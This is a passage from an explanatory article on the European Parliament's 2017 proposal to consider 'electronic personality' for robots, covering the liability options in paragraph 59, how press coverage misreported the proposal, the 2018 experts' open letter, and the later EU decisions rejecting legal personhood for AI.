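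Unlike the AI Office, an EU agency has its own line in the EU budget and a head who normally answers to a management board on which the member states sit. The AI Office's officials work for the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates with other governments over technology and trade. A critic might worry that these aims will affect a decision to fine a large American company. A defender would reply that the Commission enforces competition law while pursuing the same aims, and that a small agency would have less power against such companies.

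The subject matter has also changed. If a robotic arm or a care robot injures somebody, the investigation falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, as it would have in 2017. The AI Office would not normally investigate, because these robots are not general-purpose models. The case for a central supervisor in 2023 came largely from the sudden spread of chatbots and had little to do with robots. The chatbots' underlying models came from a few large companies, which 27 national authorities would have struggled to supervise separately.

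On balance, the EU has not created the agency Parliament proposed, although its AI Office does much of the advisory work Parliament described. The Office took its present form for reasons that arose after 2017. The AI Act leaves room for another attempt, since it requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the Office has sufficient powers and whether to "upgrade" it and increase its resources. The Act does not specify that an upgrade could make the Office independent, and the Commission will be evaluating one of its own departments.

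## Electronic personhood: what was proposed and what was reported

Electronic personality was one possible answer to a problem in liability law. The European Parliament accepted in the resolution's recitals that existing rules work when a victim can trace a robot's action to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. It concluded that those rules would fail to identify who should pay when a robot made its own decisions.

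Other recitals suggest that the gap is narrower. In them, Parliament acknowledged that product liability already applied to robots, and that a manufacturer or owner could be strictly liable for what a robot did. The hard cases are where the victim cannot prove a defect, nobody was careless and no strict liability rule applies.

### The options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. It listed six:

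- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for uninsured damage;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one fund for all smart robots and a fund for each category, and between a single fee and regular payments;
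- (e) a number in an EU register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits on liability;
- (f) electronic personality, under which the most sophisticated robots would themselves be responsible for making good the damage they caused.

Option (b) is an incomplete sentence because JURI cut Delvaux's description of what else the fund would do. In her draft, the fund would also allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for its services. The cut matters for option (f), because a robot without its own money cannot compensate anybody.

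Electronic personality appears only in this list. The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the directive, includes compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons. The Commission could have granted the whole formal request without creating any electronic persons.

### How the wording changed

Delvaux's draft went further than the resolution in several places.

| Point | Draft report, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
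|---|---|---|
| What electronic persons would have | "Specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage; no mention of rights |
| When | No time given | "In the long run" |
| Robots that decide or deal with others independently | "Applying" electronic personality to them | "Possibly applying" it |
| Existing liability rules | "Insufficient" for more autonomous robots | Autonomy "questions whether" they are sufficient |
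| Effect of a robot's autonomy on human responsibility | The more autonomous the robot, the less responsible other parties should be | The more autonomous the robot, the more responsible its trainer should be |
| Who is responsible for now | Not stated | "The responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot" |

The last two rows come from paragraph 56 of the resolution and the matching paragraph of the draft. Delvaux originally suggested that human responsibility should shrink as robots became more capable, but under the final text it would grow.

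JURI made all these changes before the plenary vote. Option (f) in the committee's January text, the Delvaux report proper, is identical to option (f) in the resolution.

Removing the word "rights" left it partly unclear what the status would involve. A robot that pays compensation must be able to own money, or at least have a fund set aside in its name. The duty to pay would therefore probably have come with some property rights, though not necessarily anything like human rights.

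### Who would pay

To compare the options, suppose a delivery robot starts a fire in a family's garage and causes €80,000 of property damage, and the robot's compensation fund holds €50,000. Assume also that the family can prove the robot caused the fire and that the law holds the manufacturer strictly liable.

| Rule | The family receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €80,000 | The manufacturer |
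| Compulsory insurance with sufficient cover | €80,000 | The insurer, out of premiums |
| The draft's fund with capped liability | €50,000 | The fund; the family bears the other €30,000 |
| Electronic personality, if the robot has only the fund and no human is liable | €50,000 | The robot's fund; the family bears the other €30,000 |

If the owner had illegally failed to insure the robot, the fund could pay €50,000 and the family could still claim €30,000 from the manufacturer, because compulsory insurance does not by itself cap anyone's liability. A weakness of strict liability is that a bankrupt manufacturer may pay nothing.

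The draft capped liability only for property damage. If the fire had instead caused €80,000 of medical costs, the family could have claimed the remaining €30,000 from the people behind the robot. Option (c) in the resolution no longer states this distinction, though option (e) still refers to limits on liability "in case of damage to property".

Under electronic personality, the family could collect the full €80,000 if the manufacturer remained liable alongside the robot, which would then be an additional defendant. Otherwise, the family could collect only what the robot had. Parliament did not specify whether the manufacturer would remain liable.

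This is why critics feared that the proposal would shield manufacturers. A manufacturer pays into a capped fund in advance, so the last €30,000 of damage costs it nothing and it has less reason to spend money on preventing the fire. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) quotes Nevejans as warning that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delvaux acknowledged the concern in an interview, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (Leaders League, 2018), saying that consumer associations and experts thought companies "might be tempted to take bigger risks".

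The objection is stronger against option (c) than against option (f). Making a robot a person and limiting its manufacturer's liability are separate decisions, and a legislator can make either without the other. It is also unclear whether the industry wanted the status. Delcker reports that some manufacturers supported it, but *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reports that the VDMA, which represents German engineering companies, had objected to the draft in June 2016.

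### What the press reported

JURI's vote on 12 January 2017 led to many headlines about electronic persons. The Daily Mail illustrated its story with three pictures of the Terminator. The committee's own press release, the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017), opened with ethical standards and accidents involving driverless cars.

Some coverage relied on Delvaux's draft after JURI had amended it. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* quoted a passage calling for rules on how a machine could be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. JURI had already replaced that passage. *Robots could be given ‘electronic person’ status*, from the British campaign group the Christian Institute, described a "22-page report" that considered what to do if robots became "self-aware". The draft is 22 pages long and contains the phrase "self-aware", which JURI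 had deleted.

Headlines also went further than the articles beneath them. Ranger's (2017) article was headlined *Robots need rights, and kill switches too, warn politicians*, but Ranger wrote more cautiously that the rules "could see robots gain a legal status". JURI's text did not call for robots to have rights. The BBC's summary was closer to the text. As reposted by Kirkpatrick (2017) in *MEPs vote on robots’ legal status*, it said that the report "looks at whether" to give robots a legal status.

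The reporting became less accurate after the plenary vote. The campaign site Gènéthique (2017) reported that MEPs had voted "for the creation of a 'legal identity' for robots". It relied on the group Europe for Family, which warned that manufacturers, owners and users would all escape responsibility. Parliament had voted for the opposite in paragraph 56, at least for the present. Gènéthique also gave 313 to 285 as the result on the whole report, but those figures are from the vote on keeping option (f). That may explain part of the mistake, since a vote to keep an option on a list for study is easily misread as a vote to adopt it.

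More than a year later, Gizmodo claimed in a photo caption that a humanoid robot could become an electronic person "under a proposed EU law". The Commission had proposed no such law. Even a fairly careful account, Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), stated that the report "proposes the introduction of" electronic personality, but added that Delvaux had wanted to start a discussion and did not regard such a status as the best solution.

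Parliament's own publicity may have contributed, because its summary in the Legislative Observatory names only three of the six options, including electronic personality. Members also described the idea in different ways. Andrejs Mamikins, an S&D member, presented it in his explanation of vote as a possible part of an insurance scheme, for cases "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed" (European Parliament, 2017).

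### The open letter of April 2018

Nevejans, who had already rejected legal personality for robots in a study for JURI, organised an open letter to the Commission in spring 2018. The Commission was then preparing its first strategy on AI. In an appeal for signatures reproduced by the trade fair SIDO Lyon (2018), Nevejans warned that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots".

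The letter remained open for signature, so the number of signatories depends on the date. Delcker counted 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. Hansens's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* gives 162 for 13 April. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives 220, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 for 8 June.

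The signatories wanted European rules on robotics but thought Parliament had based this proposal on the false assumption that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by self-learning robots. They thought science fiction and sensational press announcements had led MEPs to overestimate what robots could do. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes them calling the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

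They then rejected each legal model on which the status might rest. Treating robots as natural persons would give them human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company model would not work because a company has humans who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. A trust, in which one party manages assets for another, would still need a human trustee and would not settle who was liable.

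The human rights argument is the weakest objection to the resolution, since Parliament had not suggested treating robots as natural persons. The argument about companies is more relevant, because Delvaux had compared robots with companies herself. A legislator could answer it by requiring every robot to have a human representative, but a victim could then sue the representative or their insurer, and there would be less need for the robot to be a legal person.

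Delvaux replied on 13 April. According to Hansens, she said that the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status and did not call for one. She is right about the text. The letter quotes option (f) as a "recommendation" and leaves out the opening words of paragraph 59. Delvaux had already taken this position in early 2017, when she told EU Reporter that "we are asking the Commission to study options".

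But her own preference had shifted. Her draft had made strict liability the rule, but she now favoured holding liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She had called electronic personality "a possible way forward" in an earlier interview with Weng (*A European perspective on robot law*). By April 2018 she was telling Delcker that Parliament might conclude "that it is not a good idea".

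The strategy the Commission published on 25 April 2018 did not propose legal personality for robots. The Commission had probably settled most of the content before the letter appeared, so the letter may have had little influence on this omission.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters point out that the law already treats many non-human entities as persons. Delcker traces the idea to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. Companies now sign contracts and face lawsuits in their own names. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, argued that the existing model would break down once machines were fully autonomous, and that robots should then have a personality "like companies have". Delvaux said the idea of using such a status to raise money for victims came from experts including Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan,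 a Paris lawyer.

In practice, electronic personhood would give victims one obvious defendant, so they would not have to work out whether the programmer, manufacturer, owner or trainer was to blame. But compulsory insurance or a strict liability rule that names one responsible party would achieve the same thing. The case for personhood is stronger in contract law. Parliament noted in a recital that machines may choose their counterparts and negotiate terms themselves, and accident insurance does not determine who is bound by the resulting contract.

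Nevejans argued in her study for the European Parliament that a legal person always has human beings acting behind it, and that a robot is a tool. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, also objected to the vocabulary, telling IEEE Spectrum in *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* that a draft containing the word "person" was probably in trouble already. She also cited S.M. Solaiman, a law professor in Australia, who argued that companies qualify as legal persons but AI systems and chimpanzees do not.

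Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the legal case in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that legislators could make robots legal persons, since legal personality is a fiction that the law can grant in whole or in part. But they objected that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone a robot wronged might have no effective remedy, because the robot might own nothing and punishment would mean nothing to it.

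Researchers at Utrecht University raised two further difficulties at a seminar in May 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog. Sybe de Vries doubted that the EU had the power to create a new civil law regime for robots, although it can harmonise national laws for the single market. Others questioned the resolution's definition of autonomy as taking decisions "independently of external control or influence", because somebody has to build the robot and, at the time, the human involvement was still traceable.

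The debate has since moved from robots to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), proposed treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI system could then have, for example, only the status needed to make contracts and face sanctions for breaking them, whether or not it was conscious. The Law Commission of England and Wales also discussed legal personality for AI in a 2025 paper but did not recommend it. Opposition continues in the essay *Tool or Colleague?*, which starts its case against AI personhood from option (f) and the open letter.

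### What the EU decided

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reported in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group thought the harm they caused could generally be attributed to existing persons, and that where it could not, new laws directed at individuals would work better than creating a new kind of person. It added that an electronic person would need assets to pay claims, and that those assets would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as creditors sometimes do with companies.

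Parliament reached the same conclusion in its October 2020 resolution on liability, which Voss drafted. MEPs wrote that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so legal personality was unnecessary. They asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, along with compulsory insurance. They also kept the idea of limited liability from the 2017 list, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. In its resolution on intellectual property the same day, Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI, partly because of the effect on human creators.

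No EU law gives an AI system or a robot legal personality. The AI Act places its duties on the people, companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI. If the new Product Liability Directive covered the delivery robot in the example and the robot proved defective, its manufacturer would owe the family the full €80,000. If the robot were not defective, the family's claim would depend on national law, as it would have in 2017.
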